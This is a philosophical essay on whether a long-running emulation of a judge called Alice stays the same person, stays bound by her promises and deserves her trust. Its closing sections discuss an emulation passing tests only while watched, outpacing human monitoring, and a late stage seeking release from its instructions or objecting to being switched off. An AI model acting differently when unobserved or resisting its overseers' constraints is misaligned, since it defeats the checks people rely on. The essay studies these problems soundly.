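It also matters whether a person changes for the better or for the worse. The usual example is Phineas Gage, an American railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. His friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage" because his character had changed so much for the worse. The history is disputed. The Psychologist describes a reappraisal, led by the historian Malcolm Macmillan, according to which Gage made an impressive recovery.

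Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, told some of his 140 participants a fictional story about a kind man called Phineas who becomes cruel after an accident like Gage's. He told the others about a cruel man who becomes kind. In both versions, a character called Art thinks Phineas is the same person but has changed, while another called Bart thinks the original Phineas no longer exists and someone else is there. Participants rated whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart).

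The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he got better, although he changed by the same amount in both cases. Both averages are on Art's side, so participants on the whole thought he was still Phineas even after he became cruel. The difference between the groups is also modest compared with the disagreement within them.

In a second experiment, Tobia used Parfit's story of a young Russian who calls his socialist ideals essential to him. Participants were more inclined to say he was the same man in old age if he had moved towards giving his land to the peasants than if he had moved away from it, though calling either change an improvement is a political judgement.

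*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change, whether for better or worse, disrupts identity more than memory loss does, so the direction of the change does not fully explain the effect. It also reports that people who score high on a measure of psychopathy give morality less extra weight, or none, which suggests that the ranking partly reflects the values of the person judging.

Molouki and Bartels found that the direction of a change also affects how people see themselves. On their scale, where higher scores meant feeling less like oneself, getting worse averaged 50 across all 40 characteristics and getting better averaged 27. In a third study, with 310 participants, people expected to feel more like themselves if something they wanted to improve did improve (an average of 15) than if it stayed the same (33).

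Alice might feel the same way. If she hopes that centuries of thought will make her wiser, she may regard a wiser late stage as more truly herself than an exact copy of the woman she is at fifty. But her hopes are a poor guide to how she will change. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky compared people's predictions with how they actually changed. On average, people underestimated how much they would change and especially neglected changes for the worse.

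### The same person, or a similar one?

Starmans and Bloom (2018) object in *Nothing Personal* that many of these experiments do not separate being the same individual from being similar, a distinction Parfit illustrated with a repainted billiard ball. If participants who say "he's not the same person" mean only that he has changed a great deal, their answers are not evidence about what it takes for someone to survive.

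De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, reply that similarity can't explain why the direction of a moral change matters. A kind man who turns cruel and a cruel man who turns kind have changed by the same amount, yet people tend to say that only the second is still himself. De Freitas and colleagues think this is because people believe that everyone has a good self deep down, which becoming kind reveals and becoming cruel destroys. They also report that this belief accounted for participants' judgments of identity, while their ratings of similarity did not.

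In their rejoinder, *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, Starmans and Bloom accept the asymmetry and even this explanation of it, but deny that it has anything to do with survival. Kindness may be the most important thing about Bob even if he could lose it and still exist. If surgeons put Fred's brain into Bob's body after Bob's death, we would give the patient a new name and legal identity, which we don't do for a man who has merely become wicked.

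A later experiment supports them. In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues gave Tobia's story and question to 301 new participants and found nearly the same difference, 3.32 for decline and 2.65 for improvement. But they also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. They dropped 33 participants who answered three or more. Of the rest, 92% of those who read about the decline and 93% of those who read about the improvement said one. Both groups also agreed that the man after the accident had been through the whole history, including his earlier life as a kind or cruel man.

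This is strong evidence that most participants did not think Phineas had literally been replaced, though they may still have meant something by siding with Bart. Knobe's middle position in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* is that people can apply one concept by two standards. People can sincerely say that the man they knew has gone, even though nobody would refuse Phineas access to his bank account.

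The experiments therefore show which traits people care about most when they ask whether someone is still who they were, but not that Alice would cease to exist if her imitation lost its conscience. Knowing which traits people care about is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the imitation.

### When "still Alice" means "I approve"

Suppose by year 300 the imitation has come to believe that courts should never imprison anyone under 25. Its operators ask 100 people who knew Alice's work whether the imitation is still her. Some welcome the new view and say she has become the judge she always had the potential to be. Others think the view is reckless and say this is not the Alice they trusted.

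Suppose 90% of those who approve say "still Alice", and 50% of those who disapprove. If 80 of the 100 approve, 72 + 10 = 82 will say it. If only 20 approve, 18 + 40 = 58 will. The number changes only because the panel does, since the imitation is the same in both cases. This invented gap between the two groups is probably wider than the one Tobia measured, but any gap has some of this effect.

The fact that most people who knew Alice still recognise her after the change does not show that the change is good. If they recognise her because they approve of the change, citing their recognition as further support counts their approval twice. Their approval may be worth something, since they know the law and have thought about young offenders, but their recognition of her adds nothing to it.

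The mistake could also lead people to reject a good report. Suppose engineers in 1750 had copied a respected judge who thought slavery was acceptable, and after 300 years of reflection the imitation called slavery an atrocity. Many of the judge's admirers would have said that something had gone wrong with the imitation. People ask for centuries of reflection partly because they expect it to correct errors they can't yet see, but those who still make such an error may mistake its correction for a corruption of character.

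Operators can get better evidence by asking narrower questions, such as whether the imitation still applies the same rule to rich and poor defendants, and whether it still changes its mind when shown a mistake. People who disagree about young offenders could agree about the answers, though not about everything that follows from them.

### The Archivist and the Amnesiac

Here are two possible stages of Alice's imitation at year 300. The first, the Archivist, remembers all of Alice's life, including every case, the names of her clerks, and what her sister said at their mother's funeral. It has kept her legal skill, but it no longer cares whether a decision is fair. The second, the Amnesiac, remembers nothing of Alice's life but has kept her skill and her values, and it judges cases as she did.

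Whether the Archivist or the Amnesiac is closer to Alice depends on how we count her features. Suppose she had 1,000 features on the day of the scan, of which 900 were memories, 60 were values and traits of character, and 40 were skills. If the Archivist has lost only the 60, it keeps 94% of her features and is strongly connected to her. The Amnesiac keeps only 10%, so it is not strongly connected to her. But if memories, skills, character and values each made up a quarter of her features, the Archivist would keep 50% and the Amnesiac 75%. Parfit's definition contains no rule for dividing a mind into features, so we cannot use it to decide which count is right.

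Most participants in the Jim study would probably choose the Amnesiac. Two of the versions they read were almost identical to these cases, and they were more willing to call the patient Jim when he had lost his memories than when he had lost his conscience.

The Archivist's memories do count in its favor, though. Autobiographical memories are unique to each person, as Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) point out, whereas many judges are fair. If another judge, Beatriz, had the same values and skills as Alice, an amnesiac copy of Alice might be impossible to tell from an amnesiac copy of Beatriz except by their histories. The Archivist is clearly a continuation of Alice's life and nobody else's.

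That uniqueness doesn't make it trustworthy. People relied on Alice because she was fair, so if Beatriz is equally fair, they have as much reason to rely on her. The Archivist doesn't deserve the trust that Alice earned, but the Amnesiac does, at least in cases like those Alice decided.

If the operators confirmed the imitation's identity by asking about Alice's life, they would get this backwards, because the Archivist would answer every question and the Amnesiac would answer none. The Archivist also knows exactly how Alice would have ruled, so it could give the same rulings for as long as it had a reason to.

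The Amnesiac's loss would also be easier to repair. The operators could give it Alice's diaries and court records, and it would use them because it still cares about what she cared about. Giving the Archivist more information wouldn't help, because it already remembers all of Alice's reasons for being fair and is unmoved by them.

The imitation might still be useful if it had remained honest. The operators could ask it what Alice would have decided, instead of what it would decide itself, and treat it as an expert on her views. Honesty would then be the most important value for it to keep.

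Memory may matter more in practice than these two cases suggest, because both rest on the assumption that values can last without it. Alice may be careful with eyewitnesses because she remembers sending an innocent man to prison on the word of one. If her caution has become a habit, it could outlast the memory. If it depends on recalling his face, forgetting him would eventually make her a worse judge, as the participant who worried about Jim's character would have predicted.

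The Amnesiac has a different drawback. It judges exactly as Alice did at fifty, so 300 years of reflection have not changed its decisions, and the operators could have got the same answers by asking her. A useful late stage would have to disagree with her about something while still caring about fairness. The experiments provide little evidence about such a stage, because most of them asked about people who lost or gained decency, and very few asked about people who stayed decent but changed their minds.

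## Is the later stage bound by the original's promises, and which of them speaks for the person?

A late stage that cares about fairness as much as Alice did, but has changed its mind about what is fair, may want to break one of her promises. Suppose Alice promised a frightened witness never to reveal his name, but at year 240 the imitation decides that its report will convince nobody unless it tells his story and names him.

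The witness may have predicted from Alice's record that she would be discreet, but her promise also gave him a claim on her. If she broke it, he could say she had wronged him, and she would have to answer for it. Would the imitation have to answer to him too?

### Weaker ties and weaker claims

Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible that it matters less, or in extreme cases not at all. Most people already think this way about relatives. They accept strong duties to a sister, weaker ones to a cousin, and perhaps none to a fifth cousin. Connectedness also has degrees, so duties and deserts that depend on being the same person may weaken as it fades.

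Parfit applies this first to desert. He considers a man convicted many years after his crime, when few psychological connections link him to the man who committed it, and suggests treating him like a sane accomplice of his earlier self. Someone who planned a robbery deserves more punishment than someone who only lent the robbers a car. Similarly, the weaker the convict's connections to the criminal, the less punishment he deserves, and if they are very weak he may deserve none. Someone might object that it was just as much his crime. Parfit compares this to saying that every accomplice is just as much an accomplice, which is true in a sense but doesn't show how much punishment each one deserves.

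The court might still have other reasons to detain the man, such as reforming him or preventing further crimes. Detaining him could also deter others, provided that potential criminals care what happens to their later selves. If connections generally weaken with time, the argument is one justification for time limits on prosecution. Parfit notes that connections don't always weaken steadily, since an old man may be closer to himself as a child than to himself as a young man.

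The later version of the argument, in *Reasons and Persons*, adds a more sympathetic offender. A ninety-year-old man who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. The crime was serious, but he may no longer deserve to be punished.

If 300 years have left the imitation too weakly connected to Alice to deserve blame for her worst ruling, it doesn't deserve praise for her best ones either. And if trust is a reward that Alice earned, the imitation's share of it should shrink along with its share of the blame.

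### Making a promise and receiving one

Parfit thinks reductionism supports the claim that someone is not still committed to a promise if only weak connections link them to the person who made it. Some people believe that only short-term promises carry moral weight, and he thinks reductionism makes this belief more plausible too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) mentions a difficulty Bernard Williams saw here, which is that promises don't have degrees as connectedness does. An imitation with a quarter of Alice's features left can't keep a quarter of her promise to the witness. One possible answer is that a promise either binds or doesn't, but a binding promise can have more or less weight against other considerations. At year 1, the imitation might have to protect the witness's name even if this made its report much less convincing. At year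 240, a smaller gain in how convincing the report was might justify naming him.

The person who receives a promise can also change, but Parfit points out that this problem is easy to prevent. If I promise to help "you, and all your later selves", I am still bound however much you change. It is less clear that the maker of a promise can do the same. If I say that I and all my later selves will help you, you might reply that I can bind only my present self, much as I can't bind my neighbour.

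If I make you a promise and you then change faster than I do, I may think that I owe it to your earlier self and that you can no longer cancel it. Parfit compares this to promising a friend to look after his children, because nobody can release me from that promise once the friend has died.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's best-known example is a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. At his request, she promises to refuse, even if he himself later asks her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his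 later self.

By middle age he has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

Someone who has received a promise can usually cancel it, unless something has clouded their judgment. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his later begging, because addiction has affected his judgment. But nothing has clouded the Russian's judgment. If he is the person his wife made the promise to, he can release her, and on the usual view no wording of the promise could prevent this.

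His wife may still feel bound. She may think that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her husband, who is only the young man's later self, can't speak for him. Doing what her husband asks would then betray the young man. Parfit says that she can't just choose to see her husband this way, because seeing him this way has to express what she believes. If she asks herself whether she loves her husband, the question may baffle her until she realises that the man she loves is in the past.

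Many readers will sympathise with her, though perhaps partly because the young man was generous. If he had instead despised the peasants, made her promise never to let him give them anything, and grown kinder with age, few people would want her to keep that promise, even though she would also have made it to his earlier self. The story explains how a promise could outlast the self who received it, but is weaker evidence that people should always keep such promises.

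### Alice's instructions

Alice could ask the operators for a similar promise. Before the run, she tells them never to publish a report that recommends punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed, and to refuse if the imitation asks them to cancel this instruction. She says that anyone who would ask for that is no longer her in any sense she cares about. The operators promise. At year 240, the imitation asks them to cancel the instruction and gives a long, careful argument.

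Parfit thought it would be rare for someone to receive a promise and then change much faster than the person who made it. This would be normal when operators make a promise to an imitation running at 1,000 times human speed. After 88 days, the operators have hardly changed, but the imitation has lived through 240 years and, in the simple model without a core, has kept 3.6% of Alice's features.

The operators can first check whether something has clouded the imitation's judgment, such as a hardware fault or the effects of long isolation. If they find nothing wrong, they face the same problem as the Russian's wife. Suppose again that the scan destroyed Alice's brain and the engineers run only one copy. On Parfit's account of identity, the imitation is still Alice because its psychology stayed connected from each day to the next, so the usual rule would let it release the operators from their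 promise. They could also say, like the wife, that they made their promise to an earlier self who can no longer release anyone. Both descriptions fit the same facts, so investigating the imitation further would not tell the operators which to use.

They would have to consider what the promise was for. Alice wanted protection against a change in her values that she would have rejected, and she would have none if any sane later stage could cancel her instruction. But people also wanted the imitation to find mistakes that Alice couldn't see. If the judge copied in 1750 had made the operators promise never to publish an attack on slavery, that promise would have suppressed the most valuable part of the report.

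A better instruction would include an exception that the imitation doesn't control. Alice could name three judges she respects and let any two of them release the operators from the instruction after reading the argument. People who expect to lose the ability to make their own medical decisions can already do something like this.

### Instructions for a later self with dementia

An advance directive sets out how others should make decisions for a patient who can no longer make them. Some directives name the person who will decide, while others give instructions. The usual legal view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, is that whoever decides should follow the patient's instructions if there are any. If there are none, they should work out what the patient would have chosen. If they can't do that, they should rely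 on what is generally good for people.

The hardest cases involve patients who seem content. Suppose a woman who prizes her independence writes that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia and no longer cares about independence. She enjoys gardening and music, and when she catches pneumonia she says she wants to live.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the earlier wishes should prevail. According to Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests, such as a casual golfer's interest in playing a round, matter because of the pleasure they bring. Critical interests, such as autonomy, matter more, and someone's life really is worse if they go unmet. Dworkin also held that the earlier woman has authority over the later one because only the earlier woman is capable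 of autonomy, which he understood as the ability to act out of genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska would give more patients a say. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still value her family, even if she is too confused to act on this without help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska holds that the ability to value things is enough to give the patient's present interests authority.

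Neither argument gives Alice authority over the imitation at year 240, because it can still form convictions and act on them, perhaps better than she could. If authority comes from greater capacity, the imitation has the stronger claim. Dworkin's argument would support Alice only if damage had left the imitation unable to act on convictions of its own.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argues that we should disregard the earlier wishes of patients with incurable dementia who lead enjoyable lives. One of her reasons is that Margo, the patient at the centre of this debate, did not know what her life with dementia would be like when she wrote her directive, so following it would not really respect her autonomy. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing the outcome, and that overriding Margo's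 directive for this reason would be unjustifiably paternalistic.

Dresser's objection is stronger against Alice than against Margo. A patient with dementia may be unable to recall or weigh the reasons she once had. The late stage can look up Alice's reasons in its log, whereas Alice never heard any of the arguments that changed its mind. Engineers who kept the scan could partly make up for this by starting a fresh copy of Alice at fifty, showing it the late stage's argument and asking whether it would release the operators. A doctor has no comparable way to consult the woman who signed a directive before she developed dementia.

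Dresser was also the first to argue from lost identity. If dementia has destroyed so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the directive, then it gives one person power over another. *Descendants and Advance Directives* notes that the philosopher Allen Buchanan called this "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem".

Buchanan (1988), in *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem*, replied that staying the same person requires only modest psychological continuity. A patient who has lost even that much has probably also lost the capacities that make anyone a person. In that case, the directive doesn't bind a second person, and the first person's wishes can still count, much as wishes about property count after death.

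This reply would not work for Alice. The late stage of an emulation could reason and plan as well as anyone, so if it isn't Alice, it seems to be another person. Alice would hardly have the right to decide how that person lives or when they die just because they began as a copy of her.

Jeff McMahan's defence of earlier wishes doesn't help Alice either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the years before dementia are by far the largest closely connected part of a patient's life, so what is good for that part should count for more. But by year 240, Alice's fifty human years make up only 17% of the whole line.

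The dementia debate is most relevant to instructions about the imitation's own life. If Alice had told the operators to switch it off at year 300, a late stage that wanted to go on living could object just as the contented patient might. Her instruction about publishing is different because operators who decline to publish a report don't take control of its author's life, just as the Russian's wife didn't take control of her husband's by keeping her promise about the land. The operators could keep their promise to Alice even if the imitation were somebody else.

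### Can a later self inherit a promise?

Parfit claims only that reductionism makes his conclusions about desert and promises more plausible. It doesn't entail them. He says it may make sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments, in which case later selves could inherit commitments too. He also thinks reductionism threatens promises less than it threatens desert, possibly because promising is a convention that a change of view about personal identity might leave intact.

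Fast-running imitations would give people a strong reason to keep that convention strict. Suppose an imitation running at 1,000 times human speed promises the witness in April that it will protect his name. If promises weakened as their maker changed, this one could lapse by July merely because the imitation ran so fast, and nobody could rely on the imitation's word for long.

Governments honour treaties that long-dead ministers signed, because they have inherited the same state and its powers. Similarly, a late stage that asks people to take its report seriously because it comes from Alice is relying on her standing, and it can't fairly do that while disowning the promises that her standing partly rests on. It could announce that it no longer considers itself bound by them and stop using her name, but people would then need some other reason to trust it.

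The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a more general reason to treat the whole run as one life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, people have to think of themselves as unified in order to act; they don't discover that unity by examining their psychological connections. Someone with conflicting desires has only one body to act with, so she has to settle on one course of action. Many of her plans also take time. Writing a long judgment, for example, makes sense only if she thinks of whoever will finish it as herself.

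Although Alice's imitation has no body, it has a single report to write. At year 10 it may begin an inquiry that takes sixty years, and it would naturally think of the stage that finishes the work as itself. If that stage is carrying out a plan that Alice began, Korsgaard's view supports holding it to Alice's promises as well. But Korsgaard's view concerns how agents must think of themselves, and it doesn't guarantee that they will keep their promises. It would also do little to unite several copies that worked separately, since each could act without the others.

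*Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) accepts that Relation R is what matters in survival but denies that this changes morality. It mainly answers Parfit's defence of utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total benefit whoever receives it. The argument could also apply to promises, because it challenges the importance of connectedness, the part of Relation R that fades. Suppose someone will torture you after you develop Alzheimer's disease. Steuwer thinks you should be as horrified as if you were going to be healthy, even though you would have few connections to your present self by then. You may badly want to keep those connections, but losing them would not make the victim a stranger. Similarly, parents want their children to be successful and happy, but go on loving them if they aren't.

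Steuwer adds that if connectedness were what mattered, people would have less reason to improve themselves. A young woman from a working-class family who expects university to change her would have to discount its benefits, because they would go to someone less connected to her. He therefore thinks that the main part of Relation R is continuity, which either holds or doesn't. If he is right and the same applies to commitments, Alice's promises bind the imitation as firmly at year 300 as at year 1.

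The torture example, though, is better evidence about self-concern than about promises, because someone could dread a later self's pain without believing that the later self must keep her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case about responsibility that supports the opposite conclusion. A brain tumour gradually turns a man called Johann into the very different Sebastian. Psychological continuity holds throughout, yet we would probably deny that Johann's actions belong to Sebastian. Alice's imitation also changes completely without a break in continuity. There seems to be more reason to hold it responsible, because it changes by thinking rather than through a tumour, but continuity alone may not be enough for responsibility.

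Parfit has another argument that doesn't depend on fading. If reductionism is true, identity involves less than most people believe, so whatever depends on it may matter less, even from one day to the next. Steuwer replies that the *Mona Lisa* consists only of a poplar panel and pigments bound in oil, yet we value it no less for that. The painting is important because of how the pigments are arranged, and the relations between the events of a life may be important in the same way.

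### If Alice is still alive

Suppose the scan left Alice unharmed, as in the branch-line case. When the imitation reaches year 240, she is 88 days older. If she also loses half her remaining features every 50 years, she has kept 99.7% of those she had on the day of the scan, while the imitation has kept 3.6%. She still opposes punishing people for crimes they have not committed.

The operators can now ask her about the instruction. On the Physical Criterion, she is the person they made their promise to. If Relation R matters instead, she is far more strongly connected to that person than the imitation is. On either view, she has the better claim to decide whether to release them from the promise. She might spend a few weeks reading the imitation's argument, find it convincing and release them, and they could then publish the report without breaking their promise.

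If she isn't convinced, they should keep it. Her refusal doesn't show that the imitation is wrong, since she has thought about its argument for weeks and it may have spent decades on the subject. The imitation could be the better judge and still have no right to speak in her name. If the operators ever publish its report, they should say that she rejects it.

Steuwer's defence of whole lives is also weaker here. He says identity and continuity coincide in our world because people don't divide, but Alice and her imitation are both continuous with the same earlier woman.

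Alice and the imitation may both have inherited the promises she made before the scan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bank robber who divides into two people. Each remembers the robbery, still thinks it was justified and intends to spend the money, so we would probably hold both at least partly responsible. How a promise carries over would depend on what was promised. If Alice had promised to repay a loan of £1,000, the lender could claim the money only once, from her or from whoever controlled the imitation's funds. But she and the imitation would both have to keep the witness's name secret, because either could reveal it.

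Alice isn't bound by a promise the imitation makes in year 100, because she didn't agree to it, and the imitation isn't bound by promises she makes after the scan. The operators made their promise to Alice, and the imitation doesn't take her place as the person they promised if she dies during the run. She could decide beforehand who may release them from it after her death, and she could choose the imitation if she trusted it enough.

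## How much does the original's record tell us about the later stage?

Alice's promise gave the frightened witness a claim on her, but most people who rely on Alice have no promise from her. They expect her next decision to be fair because her earlier ones were. Her record is evidence of her dispositions, the lasting tendencies that guide what she does. It is evidence about a stage at year 300 only if enough of those dispositions remain.

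### Trust and reliance

Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from relying on them. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), uses the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied only on his habits. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on someone's good will, so it can be betrayed. People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may keep buying food there because they think new security guards will frighten poisoners off.

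Other philosophers draw the distinction differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Russell Hardin held that you can trust people who want to keep their relationship with you, because that gives them a reason of their own to look after your interests. On this account, operators would have little reason to trust an imitation that they plan to switch off as soon as it reports. Karen Jones at first held that trusting someone requires optimism about their good will and an expectation that they will be moved by the thought that you are counting on them. She later dropped the good will requirement, because a broad definition of good will covers almost any positive motive and a narrow one leaves out too much.

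Katherine Hawley thinks motives are not essential to trust. In her view, you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. If there are no leftovers one day, you have no cause to feel betrayed, but you might if the two of you had planned to eat together.

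People deciding whether to act on the imitation's report mainly need what Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which means relying on another party to do something and believing that they will do it. Like trust in the imitation's first stage, it requires lasting dispositions, not identity. Kant's neighbours could have told the time just as well by a lodger with the same habits.

Motives still matter for prediction because they affect what someone will do when circumstances change. If only fear of the guards keeps someone from stealing from the shop, that person may steal once the guards leave. Some of Alice's fair rulings may have come from good will, and others from knowing that a higher court could overturn her. The imitation will think for 300 years with no higher court to overturn it, so the most useful part of her record is the rulings she made against her own interests and that nobody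 would have corrected.

Trust requires competence as well as good will. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it. He may mean well, but he has misunderstood what the parents left to him. Over 300 years the imitation could become far more skilled at argument while caring less about fairness, and the skill would then make it more dangerous. Even on the first day, its task would differ from Alice's. People trusted her to decide cases, not to work out what an immensely powerful machine should aim at.

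### A rough estimate

Let a person's score be the share of hard cases they would decide fairly when an unfair decision would be easier. Suppose Alice scores 0.95 and the average person scores 0.60, which is the base rate. A simple estimate for a later stage is then

expected trustworthiness = base rate + retained share × (original's score − base rate).

The estimate assumes that a disposition is the sum of many independent features, and that features drawn at random from the population replace the ones that fade. Suppose fairness depends on 100 features, each of which either helps or doesn't. Alice has 95 that help, and the average person has 60. If the imitation has kept 25 of Alice's 100 features at year 100, about 24 of those help, as do about 45 of the 75 replacements, for a total of 69 out of 100, or 0.69.

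If Alice has no permanent core, 1.6% remains at year 300 and the estimate is 0.61, hardly better than for a stranger. If she has a core, 31% remains and the estimate is 0.71. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured Alice's score or anyone else's, but they suggest that choosing a good person might matter little in the end. Without a core, even a perfect score of 1 for Alice would raise the year-300 estimate by less than 0.001.

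The assumption of independence affects how far the result could be from the estimate. Suppose Alice's fairness rested on a single conviction with a 25% chance of lasting until year 100, and that a random person's conviction would replace it if it didn't last. The estimate would still be 0.69, but the imitation would be either as fair as Alice or as fair as that random person, who might be very unfair.

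It is more doubtful whether the effects of separate features simply add up. Alice's willingness to lose friends over a ruling makes her a better judge because she is fair. In someone prejudiced, the same stubbornness would do harm, since no friend could talk them out of a bad decision. A late stage that combined some of Alice's features with other people's could therefore be worse than both Alice and the average person.

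### Which features last, and what replaces them

The retained share in the formula must count only the dispositions that matter for the task. By one count, the Archivist kept 94% of Alice's features, most of them memories. The formula would then give it 0.93, which is far too high for a judge that does not care whether a decision is fair. The Amnesiac kept only 10% and would get 0.64, although it decides cases exactly as Alice did.

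Different dispositions also last for different lengths of time. Harris and colleagues cite a study in which teachers rated Hawaiian schoolchildren, who completed personality questionnaires about 40 years later. The ratings and questionnaires correlated at 0.29 for extraversion and 0.25 for conscientiousness, but 0.00 for neuroticism. A record that someone was conscientious may therefore stay informative long after a record that they were calm has become useless, although teachers may just be better at spotting conscientiousness.

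In *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007) found that virtually every justice who had served on the US Supreme Court since the 1930s moved to the left or right, and that some changed direction several times. Presidents could be reasonably certain how their appointees would vote at first, but for most justices that certainty faded within ten years. Epstein and colleagues think that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her initial views, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote that upheld a law school's affirmative action programme in 2003.

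A justice who moves left or right has not necessarily become less fair. Someone who knew O'Connor's early record might have wrongly predicted her 2003 vote and still been right that she would decide honestly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the imitation to be honest, but less so for anyone who chose Alice because they agreed with her.

Judges may not notice their own drift. Justice Harry Blackmun told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before and that the Court had moved instead. Many scholars disagree. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws, but in 1994 he wrote that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death". A late stage of the imitation could also sincerely but wrongly report that it had not changed.

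The justices' drift often had a direction, whereas the simple estimate treats drift as random. *Actors in the Judicial Process* reports that justices associated with the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, typically move to the right over time, while other justices typically move to the left. The study draws on research into group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme together. An imitation that spent centuries talking only to copies of itself might become more extreme in the same way, because the copies would think so much alike.

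The base rate is also uncertain because we have no comparison group of the same age. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) estimated how long someone with a criminal record has to go without another arrest before their risk is no higher than that of other people their age. They could do this because they knew how the risk of arrest changes with age in the general population. Nobody has such figures for 350-year-olds, and ordinary human beings may be a poor guide to how fair a mind tends to be after 300 years of solitary thought.

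In the formula, the base rate is the score of whatever replaces Alice's lost features. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Share of Alice's features left | Replacements score 0.30 | Replacements score 0.60 | Replacements score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 31% (year 300, with a core) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 25% (year 100, no core) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 1.6% (year 300, no core) | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

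A score of 0.30 might fit an imitation that has grown careless or fanatical, while 0.99 would fit one whose reflection mostly replaces Alice's faults with better habits. The second imitation becomes more trustworthy as it keeps less of Alice, which is roughly what people hope for when they ask it to think for so long.

No one can tell from Alice's record which of these will happen. It might contain a hint, for example if she was fairer at fifty than at forty. But during those ten years she had colleagues who argued with her, higher courts that corrected her, and defendants in front of her, so any improvement is weak evidence about what she would become after three centuries without them.

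### Earning trust afresh

The late stage could also earn trust through its own conduct. Hardin described rational trust as a rough estimate of whether someone will be trustworthy, which you correct as new evidence comes in. Suppose the operators start from 0.61 and give that estimate as much weight as ten observed cases. They then watch the late stage decide 40 hard cases, all of them fairly. Their new estimate is

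(10 × 0.61 + 40) ÷ 50 = 0.92.

If the operators had started from 0.71 because they believed that Alice had a core, they would have reached 0.94. After only 40 cases, their initial belief about how much of Alice is left has little effect on the estimate. This assumes that the first estimate carries the weight of ten cases. Operators who were more confident in it would need more cases to change it.

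A criminal record can also become less informative with age. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway used police data on people born in 1942 in the American city of Racine. They found that about seven years after someone's last recorded contact with the police, their risk of offending was barely distinguishable from that of someone with no record. *Long-Term Recidivism Studies Show That Desistance Is the Norm* reviews later research and puts the period at about ten years for most adults and five for juveniles. The passing of time may not be the whole explanation, because these people had also spent those years without offending, and anyone who reoffended had a new record. Similarly, 240 unexamined years would make Alice's record old without providing any newer evidence about the imitation.

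Someone has to rely on the late stage before it can show that it deserves to be relied on. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car despite suspecting it will be misused, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. It makes sense when the worst likely outcome is a damaged car, so operators could try it with small, reversible decisions. It would be reckless with a report that might determine what a very powerful machine does.

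Checking on the imitation is safer, but the results can mislead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if you secretly follow someone's car to make sure they drive straight home, you are no longer trusting them. Following them does show you how they drive when they think they are alone, but only if they don't notice you. An imitation that knows its operators read its log and set it test cases is like a driver who has noticed. The Archivist could pass every test while it thought someone was watching, but act differently when it thought it was unobserved.

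### Too fast to check

The imitation's speed makes the problem worse. If it thinks in words, at the 144,000 words a day assumed earlier, someone reading 250 words a minute needs 9.6 hours to read one subjective day. At 1,000 times human speed, the imitation lives through another 400 subjective days in that time. To read the whole run as it happened, the operators would need about 1,200 people reading for eight hours a day, with no time allowed for thinking about what they read.

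Twelve people could read a random 1% of the days, which would probably be enough to notice that the imitation had become generally careless or cruel. But they would be unlikely to catch a rare but decisive failure. If the imitation distorted a crucial argument on just one day, they would have a 99% chance of missing it.

Evidence about the late stage also goes out of date. If a panel spends 30 days studying the imitation's behavior at year 100, the imitation will have reached year 182 by the time the panel finishes. In the simple model without a core, it will have kept only 32% of the features the panel studied. The operators could keep the evidence current by pausing the imitation while people read. But reading everything would take one person about 360 years at eight hours a day, so pausing gives up the speed that made the proposal attractive.

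### Questions without known answers

Checking also requires some way to recognise a good answer. The operators can test the late stage on old cases that experienced judges agree about, or on facts they can look up. But they built the imitation to answer a question whose answer they don't know, so they can't check that answer in the same way.

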